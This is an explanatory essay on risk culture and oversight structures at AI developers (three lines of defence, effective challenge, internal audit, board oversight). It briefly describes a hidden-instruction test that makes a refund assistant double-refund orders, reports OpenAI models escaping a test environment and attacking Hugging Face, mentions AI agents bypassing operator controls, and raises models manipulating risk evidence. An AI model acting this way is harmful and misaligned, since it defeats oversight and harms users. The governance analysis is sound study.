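# Risk culture in organisations that build AI: lines of defence, effective challenge and independent oversight

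## What risk culture means and how it entered AI guidance

Risk culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk. Bank supervisors took up the term after the 2008 financial crisis, and it has since entered official guidance for organisations that build AI. That guidance also covers more formal arrangements, including separate lines of responsibility for risk, expert challenge of design decisions, internal audit, board oversight and outside assessors. All of these exist because people are poorly placed to judge the safety of what they have built.

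### A release decision

An invented case shows the difficulty. A software company has built an assistant that answers customers' emails for online shops and can issue refunds on its own. Launch is twelve days away, the sales staff have promised the date to a large retailer, and the company has spent nine months and $9 million on the product. A tester hides instructions in some emails telling the assistant to refund an order twice, and it does so in 7 of 200 trials. When the team meets, one engineer points out that the tester used last week's version of the filter that screens incoming mail. Another says all seven failures came from a single template, which no real fraudster would write. The product manager adds that staff check a sample of refunds anyway. After an hour, they agree to launch on time and look at the filter again in the next release.

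Each of those reasons might be true. The tester could settle the point about the filter in an afternoon by running the same 200 emails against the current version. No one in the room requests the rerun because doing so isn't part of their job.

Part of what happened in that room is groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to protect its consensus rather than examine it. Members keep doubts to themselves because the others seem convinced, and each takes the others' silence for agreement. An engineer who came in worried about a failure rate of 3.5 per cent hears three colleagues explain it away and concludes that she has missed something. Her manager then counts four people in favour, although only one of them may have thought it through.

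The $9 million already spent also influences the meeting, though it should not. Treating past spending and effort as a reason to carry on is the sunk cost fallacy. The company has lost that money whether it launches or waits, so only future costs can differ between the options. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, gives the usual rule for estimating them in the Playbook to its AI guidance, which is that risk is roughly impact multiplied by likelihood. Suppose that delaying the launch to repair the filter would cost $1 million, and that a fraud ring which found the weakness before the repair would cost the company $20 million. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, launching on time carries an expected loss of $2 million, so the company should wait. If the chance is 4 per cent, the expected loss is $800,000, so the company should launch.

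The decision therefore depends on whether the likelihood is above or below 5 per cent, and the people who supply that figure are the ones who promised the date. Commercial pressure usually influences such decisions this way, without anyone having to lie. The three explanations offered in the meeting are enough to move an honest estimate from 10 per cent to 4.

The company cannot simply exclude the developers from the judgement, because they know the system better than anyone. But they also chose the filter and listed the attacks it should stop, and an engineer who did not think of an attack while building the product is unlikely to think of it when checking the product.

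### Risk culture, the governing body and assurance

The definition of risk culture given above follows one that the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, published in 2009. The institute defined risk culture as the norms and traditions of behaviour that determine how people "identify, understand, discuss, and act on" the risks their organisation faces. People never fully agreed on the wording. *Risk culture survey*, a trade article that quotes the 2009 definition, describes an industry still struggling with questions of definition and organisation after supervisors had issued guidance on risk culture.

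That guidance came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014) describes risk culture as an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours related to risk awareness, risk taking and risk management. In a sound risk culture, people make sure that emerging risks are "recognised, assessed, escalated and addressed in a timely manner". These four verbs can serve as a test. The refund team recognised its problem, but it assessed the problem by argument when it could have rerun the trials, did not escalate it, and put off addressing it until the next release.

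Mondaq's *OSFI consultation on culture and behaviour risk* reports that Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, defines culture as the commonly held values, mindsets, beliefs and assumptions that guide how people should behave, and risk culture as the part of it that concerns risk and risk-taking. The distinction is useful to an AI company because a laboratory can be friendly, hard-working and intellectually open, and its staff may still feel that raising a problem in launch week lets colleagues down.

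In its consultation draft of the *Guidance* (2013), the FSB said that failures of risk culture were often considered a root cause of the global financial crisis and of later scandals such as the "London whale" trading losses and the manipulation of the LIBOR interest rate. Supervisors reached this judgement in hindsight, when it is easy to make, because an investigator can find signs of a bad culture in almost any firm that has lost a great deal of money. The FSB was careful not to define a "good" or "bad" culture, partly because corporate and national cultures differ, and gave supervisors guidance for assessing practices and attitudes.

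The governing body is the board of directors or its equivalent, which oversees management. In a young company it may consist of two founders and an investor. In a case like the refund assistant, the board helps most by deciding, months before the test result, how much risk the company will accept. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of the institute's AI guidance, recommends putting risk tolerances in writing and demonstrating before deployment that the remaining risk does not exceed them. If the refund company's board had agreed in March that no product would ship if hidden instructions succeeded in more than 1 of 200 trials, the people at the November meeting would have had much less to discuss. The team could still have asked for an exception, but it would have needed someone else's approval.

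Assurance means an independent, evidence-based judgement on whether risk controls work. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of protective measures for computer systems, distinguishes functionality, which is how strong a control is, from assurance, which is "the measure of confidence" in the capability that the control provides. The refund company's current filter may be strong enough to stop all 200 emails, but the company has no assurance of this until someone runs them through it.

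### Independence of reporting line, pay and mind

An assurance has little value if the person giving it depends on the person who wants it. This dependence can take several forms, and a company that removes one often leaves the others in place.

A checker has an independent reporting line if she does not answer to the manager whose work she reviews. NIST describes structures in which the people who test and evaluate AI systems are independent of the developers and report through a risk management function or directly to executives. At the refund company, the tester works for the product manager, who can take no action on her result. If she reported to the chief executive, the product manager would have to persuade someone with no stake in the filter's design.

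The chief executive may have a large stake in the launch date, and so may the tester if her bonus depends on it. In its 2009 principles on pay, the FSB held that financial firms should pay risk-control staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and in proportion to their importance to the firm. Both conditions matter, because a firm that pays these staff independently but badly will soon have weak ones. Independence is particularly difficult for AI companies because many pay staff partly in shares. The value of those shares depends on the whole company's performance, so a tester who moves to another department still has a financial interest in a successful release.

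Independence of mind is the ability to reach a judgement on the evidence and hold to it when colleagues disagree. A tester who reports to the board and draws a fixed salary may still go easy on a filter, perhaps because she helped design it or likes the engineers. NIST's Measure 1.3 partly addresses this by calling for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. Distance from the original work helps but does not guarantee independence of mind. Outsiders can check reporting lines and pay in an organisation chart or employment contract, but they can judge independence of mind only from conduct, such as how often reviewers have delivered unwelcome findings and what became of them.

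### What NIST asks of AI developers

These ideas reached AI developers in the United States largely through NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST wrote it over 18 months with contributions from more than 240 organisations in industry, academia, civil society and government, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* resource page. The Framework groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has numbered outcomes, such as Govern 4.1, and a companion document, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve them.

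The two documents differ considerably on risk culture, though readers often treat them as one. In the Framework itself, Govern 4.1 is a single sentence calling for policies and practices that foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI systems. NIST does not mention separate teams there, or anyone's authority to stop a release. A company could hold a few workshops and plausibly claim to have met the outcome.

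Under Govern 4.1 of the Playbook, NIST notes that organisations in some industries use three or more "lines of defense", in which separate teams are responsible for development, risk management and auditing. It says this arrangement may be impractical for smaller organisations and suggests "effective challenge", a practice that originated in bank supervision. In this practice, experts who have "the authority and stature" to make changes question important design and implementation decisions. Their authority and stature matter most. The refund company had plenty of people capable of questioning the launch but had given none of them the power to delay it.

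The Playbook is not quite consistent on how effective challenge relates to the three lines. Its explanatory text presents effective challenge as a substitute for firms that lack the resources for three lines. The suggested actions just below it list the three lines as one way to produce effective challenge, alongside model audits and red-teaming, which is adversarial testing by people independent of the developers. The second reading is the better guide because it makes challenge the purpose and leaves the organisation to choose the means. It also implies that a large company with three well-staffed departments has achieved little if none of them can get a decision changed.

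Govern 2.1 shows a similar gap between the documents. The Framework calls for documented roles and lines of communication that are clear to everyone involved. NIST's Playbook goes much further, suggesting that organisations manage testing separately from development so that testers can independently correct a system's course. It says this separation "may help counter implicit biases such as groupthink or sunk cost fallacy" and make risk work harder to bypass or ignore. It also recommends policies against conflicts of interest, confirmation bias (the habit of looking for evidence that one is right) and market incentives that interfere with risk management.

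Besides separation of duties, NIST wants a culture in which "empowered" people can question design decisions and have them corrected before the risks become ingrained. Timing matters a great deal here. If a reviewer questions the refund assistant's power to issue money when the project is in its second month, the team has to change a plan, but the same question twelve days before launch could put a contract at risk. The Playbook therefore also brings in legal, compliance and risk staff at the start of the design process.

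### Voluntary guidance under revision

NIST's Framework is voluntary. NIST tells users that they may select some outcomes and leave others, and that the actions are not a checklist. A company that adopts the inventory of AI systems but skips the independent testers is using the Framework as NIST allows.

The text may also change. NIST says on the main page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* that it is revising version 1.0, and it plans to update the Playbook afterwards. No revised version had appeared by October 2026. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 2.1 and Govern 4.1 deal with none of these subjects, so the instruction gives NIST no reason to change them. Govern 3 is more likely to change because it concerns workforce diversity.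 NIST justifies it partly with an argument relevant to groupthink, that a diverse team shares ideas and assumptions more openly and so finds problems sooner.

In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department to keep the Framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They praised the Framework for being voluntary and for providing a common language, and wrote that companies had invested heavily in putting it into practice. The letter is good evidence that companies use the Framework and are comfortable with it, but little evidence of whether it has ever changed a release decision. NIST has not shown that it has. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short chapter of the Framework, NIST left evaluation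 of the Framework's effects to future work and encouraged users to do their own checks in the meantime.

Newer federal guidance remains voluntary. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That month, NIST also released for public comment a revised draft on managing technology risk across an enterprise, with sections updated to better reflect risk culture (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026).

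Formal structure gives someone the duty to question a decision, but culture strongly influences whether that person does so. If the refund company had had a separate testing manager and a written risk tolerance, someone would have been responsible for requesting the rerun. With the launch twelve days away, whether that person spoke up would have depended a good deal on how the company had treated the last employee who delayed something.

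## How three lines of defence divide responsibility for risk

The three lines of defence model divides responsibility for risk among three groups in one organisation. The first line takes and manages risk, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third independently checks both. At the company with the refund assistant, the engineers and the product manager would be the first line. A risk officer with a duty to ask for the rerun would be in the second, and an internal auditor who later looked into why nobody had asked would be in the third.

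### From banking to general use

Jonas Schuett, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) to show how AI companies could adopt the three lines of defence model. Its origins are unclear. Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control, and thinks it took shape in the late 1990s or early 2000s. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, suggested a similar approach to overseeing risk. The first explicit mention probably came in 2003, either in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or in a paper by Roman Kräussl.

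A bank trader who earns a bonus on a profitable position has a reason to think the position is safe. The bank therefore has a risk department set a limit on the position, and auditors periodically check whether the department enforces it.

The three lines of defence model became popular after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators began to focus more on the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk, and on the board's risk committee. The Basel Committee recommended the model in 2012, and the European Banking Authority did so later. Many professional risk managers first heard of it in those years.

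The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the best-known version of the model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The revision dropped "of defence" from the title because the institute wanted the model to cover pursuing an organisation's objectives as well as protecting against loss. Most people still use the old name.

In the 2020 version, the governing body delegates responsibility to management and oversees internal audit, and both report back to it. The first and second lines are part of management, and a chief risk officer who is separate from the product team may still work for the same chief executive. Only the auditors are outside management, so a company that wants its risk staff to be independent has to add its own protections.

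### Who does what in an AI company

In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted the three lines of defence model, although the big companies did have internal auditors. His proposal puts the people who build AI systems in the first line because they are closest to the risk. Responsibility starts with the manager of each AI product at a large technology company, or with the senior researcher who leads each project at a research laboratory. It then passes up through the managers of wider areas to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility between executives because that would dilute it.

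People in the first line have to find, estimate and reduce the risks of their own systems. They might study databases of past incidents, try to break into their own product, or let customers use a model only through the company's servers. They also have to tell the governing body how much risk remains.

The second line consists mainly of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. Its members draft policies, train staff and advise on matters that researchers cannot settle alone, such as what a new law requires. They also monitor and challenge the first line's work. Schuett suggests that they use indicators such as the number of incidents and the percentage of staff who have been trained. A fall in reported incidents may mean that the systems have become safer, but it may also mean that people have stopped reporting.

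A chief risk officer is the one person accountable for the risk management process. In Schuett's plan, she reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Her access to the committee matters most when the chief executive is pressing for a release.

Most big technology companies already have a risk team, but Schuett found that these teams dealt mainly with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. He would widen their duties rather than create a separate AI risk team, which could make it unclear who is responsible for what. The laboratories usually had no risk team and would have to create one or give the work to named people elsewhere.

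A team's place in the model depends partly on whether it can make decisions. Lawyers who write opinions for the product team and have no power to decide belong to the second line, but if they are responsible for ensuring the company complies with the law, they belong to the first.

Schuett tentatively concludes that companies should generally avoid giving the second-line role to technical safety teams, which study how to make models behave as intended, or to ethics and policy teams. His reason is that these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A researcher who studies why models deceive people, for example, may not think it is her job to find out whether anyone has tested the safeguards on next month's release. A company that gave these teams the role anyway would have to prepare them for it, and Schuett suggests using workshops to do so.

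Safety researchers would also have a conflict of interest in the second line, because they often build the filters and training methods that are supposed to make a model safe and would be reviewing their own work. But hardly anyone else in the company can tell whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. If the safety researchers stay out, the second line may consist of lawyers who have to accept what the researchers tell them. A company could reduce the problem by moving a few experienced testers permanently to the risk team, with separate pay and a separate manager. They would need time to keep up with the research, or their knowledge would soon be out of date.

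### One test result and three lines

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could cause serious harm if someone misused it or if it acted without permission. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports OpenAI's conclusion that its Astra model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI had said earlier that Astra might reach this level, then gathered more evidence and ran more tests before concluding that it did. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

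In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release if a model can break into at least 10 of 40 well-protected test systems. The testers, who work for the head of research, find that a new model breaks into 9.

The research lead has to decide what the score means. She concludes that the model is below the threshold and proposes releasing it with the existing safeguards. She sends the risk team her recommendation, the score, the test settings and the full record of what the model did.

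An analyst on the risk team who used to work in computer security sees from the settings that the model had one attempt at each system, and from the record that it ran out of time on six. A real attacker could try all week, so she asks for a rerun with five attempts and a longer time limit, and the model breaks into 14 systems. The chief risk officer tells the head of research that the model has reached the threshold. He accepts this and delays the release by five weeks to add safeguards. If he had refused, the chief risk officer could have taken the disagreement to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. She sends both of them the two scores, the reason for the difference and her estimate of the risk that will remain.

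Internal audit comes in later and has no say over the release. The auditors receive the framework, the records of both tests and the approvals, and judge whether the process works. They look at the last eight dangerous-capability tests and find that three others also allowed a single attempt, because no written rule sets a minimum. The risk team caught the problem this time because one analyst happened to know how attackers behave. The auditors also find that staff had been using the new model inside the company for two weeks before the rerun. They report both findings to the board's audit committee, and the board tells management to write minimum test settings and bar internal use until the risk team has reviewed the results.

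The process depended on the score being close to the threshold. If the first test had produced 3 out of 40, the analyst would probably have worked on something else that afternoon.

### Why the lines must fail independently

Three checks are better than one only if they tend to miss different things. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at an AI company.

Suppose a developer's systems contain 1,000 defects and each line misses 20 per cent of the defects it looks for. The first line misses 200, the second misses 40 of those, and the third misses 8, or 0.8 per cent of the original total. This calculation assumes that the defects one line misses are no harder than any others for the next line to find.

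That assumption is rarely safe when the three groups work for one company. Suppose each line still misses 200 defects in 1,000, but 100 of those fall in a blind spot that all three share, so no line catches them. Each line also independently misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine, so about 1.2 of these get past all three lines (900 × (1/9)³). In total, about 101 defects get through, or 10.1 per cent. That is more than twelve times as many as when all the misses were independent, although each line misses no more defects than before.

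In general, if each of *n* lines misses a share *m* of all defects, and a share *s* of all defects lies in a common blind spot, the share that gets past every line is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × [(*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)]ⁿ

Adding more lines shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves *s* unchanged. A fourth line of the same quality would reduce the number of defects that get through from 101 to 100. Halving the shared blind spot instead, with each line still missing 200 defects overall, would reduce it to about 54.

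All three lines can have the same blind spot if they rely on the same list of test systems. If the 40 systems on it include no industrial machinery, the researchers, the risk team and the auditors may all study the results carefully and learn nothing about attacks on a water plant. Pay can also create a common blind spot if everyone holds shares whose value depends on the launch.

AI developers that use their own models as reviewers may be creating a newer blind spot. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's model, Claude, reviews an assessment of whether Anthropic's models might have hidden harmful tendencies. Claude may well find errors that people overlook, but if Anthropic's models did have such tendencies, Claude might share them. A related danger is that models could have manipulated the evidence behind a risk assessment. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling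 Policy* (2026), recommends that developers carefully consider this possibility once AI can automate the work of top research teams.

### Criticisms from banking

Schuett collects the main criticisms of the model, most of which come from people who study banks. Arndorfer and Minto argued in 2015 that the people who take risks often have the wrong incentives, because banks have historically rewarded them for putting profit ahead of safety. The other two lines are meant to counter those incentives, but a risk team that has to fight the product team over every release will lose some of the fights. A company therefore also has to change what it rewards, for instance by giving credit to a manager who finds a serious fault in her own product and delays it.

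Arndorfer and Minto also found the second line too close to the people it was supposed to challenge, and often short of the skills to challenge them. These faults are hard to fix together. A risk analyst learns how models work by spending her days with researchers, and after a year she may think as they do. If she keeps her distance, she stays independent but may not notice that one attempt per system is too few. Rotating experienced researchers through the risk team for several years might help, provided that their next promotion doesn't depend on the people they reviewed. Arndorfer and Minto had a related doubt about internal audit, because its value depends on the knowledge and experience of individual auditors.

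Another common criticism is that the model gives a false sense of security. Davies and Zhivitskaya wrote in 2018 that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The research lead in the invented case might have examined her test settings more carefully if she had known that nobody else would. This possibility undermines the earlier arithmetic, which took the quality of each line as fixed. If each line becomes less careful because the others are there, and misses 40 per cent of defects, three independent lines together miss 6.4 per cent, which is more than a single careful team that misses 5 per cent.

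Schuett answers that confusion over responsibility is worse without the model. Two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with a risk, and assigning the risk to a named person prevents this. He is probably right about risks that would otherwise have no owner. For risks that already have a careful owner, adding reviewers could make things worse, and a company should tell the owner plainly that she is still responsible.

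In 2015, Zhivitskaya reported the complaint that the three-lines model is bureaucratic and expensive. Extra layers of oversight may reduce risk, but they also slow work down. Schuett replies that the right balance depends on the stakes, and that for catastrophic risks a company should accept some duplicated work rather than leave a gap. That is reasonable for an AI model that can break into well-protected computer systems, but three departments would be hard to justify for an assistant that drafts holiday messages.

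Zhivitskaya also noted that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and may not realise this. In the invented case, the analyst could challenge the score because she had received the settings and the full record. With a one-page summary, she would have read "9 out of 40, below threshold" and approved it. A company can solve much of this problem by giving risk staff direct access to test records. Circulating reports widely also helps. Anthropic has committed to sharing its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom should be able to spot an omission.

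Arndorfer and Minto's remedy was a fourth line of supervisory authorities and external auditors, who would work closely with internal audit. Outsiders have different employers and careers, so they are less likely to share the company's blind spots. They lose some of this advantage if they rely on the same tests and documents as everyone else. Other writers have proposed five lines. Davies and Zhivitskaya thought more lines would overcomplicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators wanted the change. A fourth line is worth adding if it provides evidence that the company did not produce, such as results from tests that outsiders designed and ran themselves.

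Schuett takes the criticisms seriously but does not think they discredit the model, since most of them concern how companies implement it. A sceptic could object that this makes the model very hard to refute, because its defenders can always blame poor implementation when a bank with three lines of defence collapses.

### Evidence on whether the model works

Surveys show that the model is widespread. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent said their organisation followed the institute's version. That figure excludes respondents who did not know the model, so the true share was lower. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 per cent said they had adopted it, rising to 96 per cent among financial institutions. Both surveys questioned auditors, who are themselves one of the three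 lines, and neither shows whether a second line had ever stopped anything.

Schuett found no good studies of whether the whole model reduces risk. The closest was a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, which linked first-line and second-line practices to better financial performance, but a company can make more money without becoming safer for other people. Most of the remaining research covers only internal audit. For example, a survey involving audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units.

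Schuett suggests several reasons for the shortage of evidence, which he calls speculative. Researchers cannot easily run randomised trials on how companies are organised. Companies also implement the model in different ways, which makes them hard to compare, a point Schuett credits to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Scholars may also prefer to study profits because practitioners care about them. Schuett treats past banking scandals as weak evidence against the model. He also considers its popularity weak evidence in its favour, since companies may keep an arrangement mainly because they already have it.

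Two studies of banks come closer to the question, although they examine the power of risk officers rather than the three lines as a whole. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large US banking groups, using measures such as the chief risk officer's seniority and pay. During the financial crisis, groups that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, performed better and had less exposure to rare but very large losses. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

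In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared banks' share returns and return on equity during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Common measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly not linked to better performance.

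These results support Schuett's advice that a chief risk officer should have a route to the board, but they do not prove that the route protected the banks, because powerful risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. A cautious board may appoint a strong risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well in 2008 whoever held the post. The risk officer's power may be more a sign of a good risk culture than a cause of safety. Measuring the index a year earlier shows which came first, but it does not rule out this explanation, because a bank that is cautious one year is usually cautious the next.

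The findings are even less certain when applied to AI. The bank studies measured losses that fell largely on the banks and their shareholders, while much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people with no connection to its developer. Banks could also estimate risk from long records of bad loans, whereas a developer testing a new capability may have only a few weeks of results.

### Management roles at Anthropic and OpenAI

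The large AI developers have created their own risk roles, which do not fit neatly into the three lines. Anthropic's main one is the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company promised to appoint one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the version in force since July 2026, the officer is responsible for implementing and interpreting the policy, approving decisions to develop or deploy models, reviewing major contracts and receiving reports of possible breaches.

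Anthropic's experts draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

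The board and the trust must approve a report themselves if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. This requirement is sensible because the argument is convenient and any developer with a competitor can make it.

By Schuett's test, the officer does second-line work when monitoring compliance and handling reports of breaches, but makes a management decision when approving a release. The approval power has an advantage, because the company cannot ignore the officer as it could an adviser. But it also means that the officer helps make the same decisions that he or she checks for compliance with the policy. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report breaches to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to a board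 member. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

It also matters who holds the post. AI Productivity, a trade website, reported that in 2024 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer. Schuett names both of these jobs as examples of the executive at the top of the first line. A chief science officer has the knowledge and standing to stop a release, which many bank risk officers lacked, but he would also be judging the work of his own researchers.

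In 2025 OpenAI brought its safety governance together under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The company said the rotation was meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides.

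This is closer to the textbook second line, which advises and challenges but does not decide. A committee can also draw on more kinds of expertise than one officer. But the chief executive can overrule it, and a leader who expects to return to a research team next year may be reluctant to annoy the people who run that team. The arrangement may change, as OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

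### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI also had a preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In the summer of 2026 the company reorganised its safety work, and people still disagree about what happened to the team.

OpenAI's reorganisation began in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reported that an executive in charge of both safety and research would replace him. That month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

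In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper's account, relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before its planned sale of shares to the public. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

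Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian report on the same story, added that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February and was staying at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself. The report noted that OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, and expressed doubt that the pattern was a coincidence.

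OpenAI rejected the account on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget corrected its earlier story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It understood that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer led it.

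Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added OpenAI's denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that OpenAI did not dispute that the work was divided among senior staff by subject. Both sides therefore agree that Scandinaro has left the post and that different people lead on different risks. They disagree about whether the remaining staff still form a team. To settle this, outsiders would need to know whether the group keeps its own staff and budget and still produces a joint assessment of each model.

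In the three lines model, who can challenge a release matters more than what each line is called. Specialists who work alongside researchers probably know more about their subjects than a central team would. A single head of safety can bring their findings together, which answers much of the worry that no one will see the whole picture. OpenAI also acted on risk during these months. Free Press Journal reported that the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August and stopped much of its Astra work until it could meet a stricter security standard.

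After the July merger, the head of safety may answer to an executive who is also responsible for research. That executive would have to weigh safety warnings against research progress within the same department. OpenAI did not say in its August statement whom Jain reports to, or whether she can take a finding to the board without that person's permission.

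## Internal audit and board oversight

Directors can overrule a company's executives, but they depend on those executives for most of what they know about the company. Non-executive directors, who have no management job, work part-time. One might attend six meetings a year and read a few hundred pages before each, nearly all written by executives or their staff. An executive who wants to release a model can mislead such a director without lying, by putting the reassuring test on the first page and the worrying one in an appendix.

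*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) treats board oversight as a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives (its agents) do the work and know more about it. Internal audit, the third line of defence, gives the board information that does not pass through those executives. For example, a chief risk officer might report that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, would tell the board how far to trust that report, and might point out that the testers had tested the model only in English.

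### Internal audit and audits by insiders

People also use "internal audit" loosely for any check by a company's own staff. An engineer from another team who tests the refund assistant and reports to its product manager is doing an internal audit in this loose sense, but that doesn't give the company an internal audit function. Schuett reserves the term for a function that evaluates the company's risk management and controls, is independent of senior management and reports to the board. While the engineer tests whether the filter works, an internal auditor examines why the company believed it worked and whether the same way of checking would catch the next fault.

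Internal auditors can come from outside the company. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare an in-house team, an outside firm, and a mix in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. They favour the mix because the executive can decide who sees the most sensitive records, while the specialists add skills and credibility.

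### An audit from charter to follow-up

The board approves a charter that sets out what internal audit may examine and gives auditors the right to see records and question staff. The charter should also give the board sole authority to hire and dismiss the chief audit executive and set their pay, so that a chief executive who dislikes a report cannot replace its author. The chief audit executive sends findings to the board's audit committee and meets its members regularly without other executives present.

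She then proposes a plan for the coming months, which the board approves. Riskier areas are audited more often, so auditors might examine access to unreleased models twice a year and travel expenses once every three years. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors at a frontier developer work at three levels: the model (whether capability tests and filters are reliable), the systems around it (such as access controls, logs and incident response) and governance (who can approve or stop a release).

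Auditors need more than policies and organisation charts, and may have to interview staff and read incident records, test results, logs and code. Technical records allow the best assurance, but each person with access to them is another potential target for attackers. A company can reduce this risk by limiting how long auditors have access, or by having them read the most sensitive material in a secure room where they cannot copy it.

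In the invented case of the developer whose model broke into 14 of 40 test systems, the board told management to bar internal use of new models until the risk team had reviewed the results. A year later, the auditors do fieldwork to check whether management has complied. They draw a random sample of 20 from the 400 requests staff have made for access to unreleased models since the board's instruction. For each request, they compare when the computer system granted access with when the risk team gave its approval. In three cases, access came before approval. The engineers explain that the system automatically opens a model to its developers when training ends, regardless of the risk team's decision.

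A sample of 20 is good at revealing common failures and poor at revealing rare ones. If staff broke the rule in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one breach is roughly

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the auditors check 20 cases, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding a breach if staff broke the rule 10 per cent of the time, but only a 33 per cent chance if staff broke it 2 per cent of the time. A 2 per cent rate means eight breaches in 400 cases, which would be tolerable for expense claims but not for a model that can break into computers. The auditors would do better to have software compare all 400 pairs of times, which is a simple form of continuous auditing.

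The auditors report the rule, what they saw, the cause, the possible consequences and the change they recommend. Managers can dispute the facts before the report goes to the audit committee, but they cannot edit the conclusion. They also name someone to repair the fault and set a deadline. After the deadline, the auditors test again and close the finding only if no one gets access before approval. If the head of research prefers to leave the fault unrepaired, the chief audit executive tells the board, which can accept the risk or require the repair.

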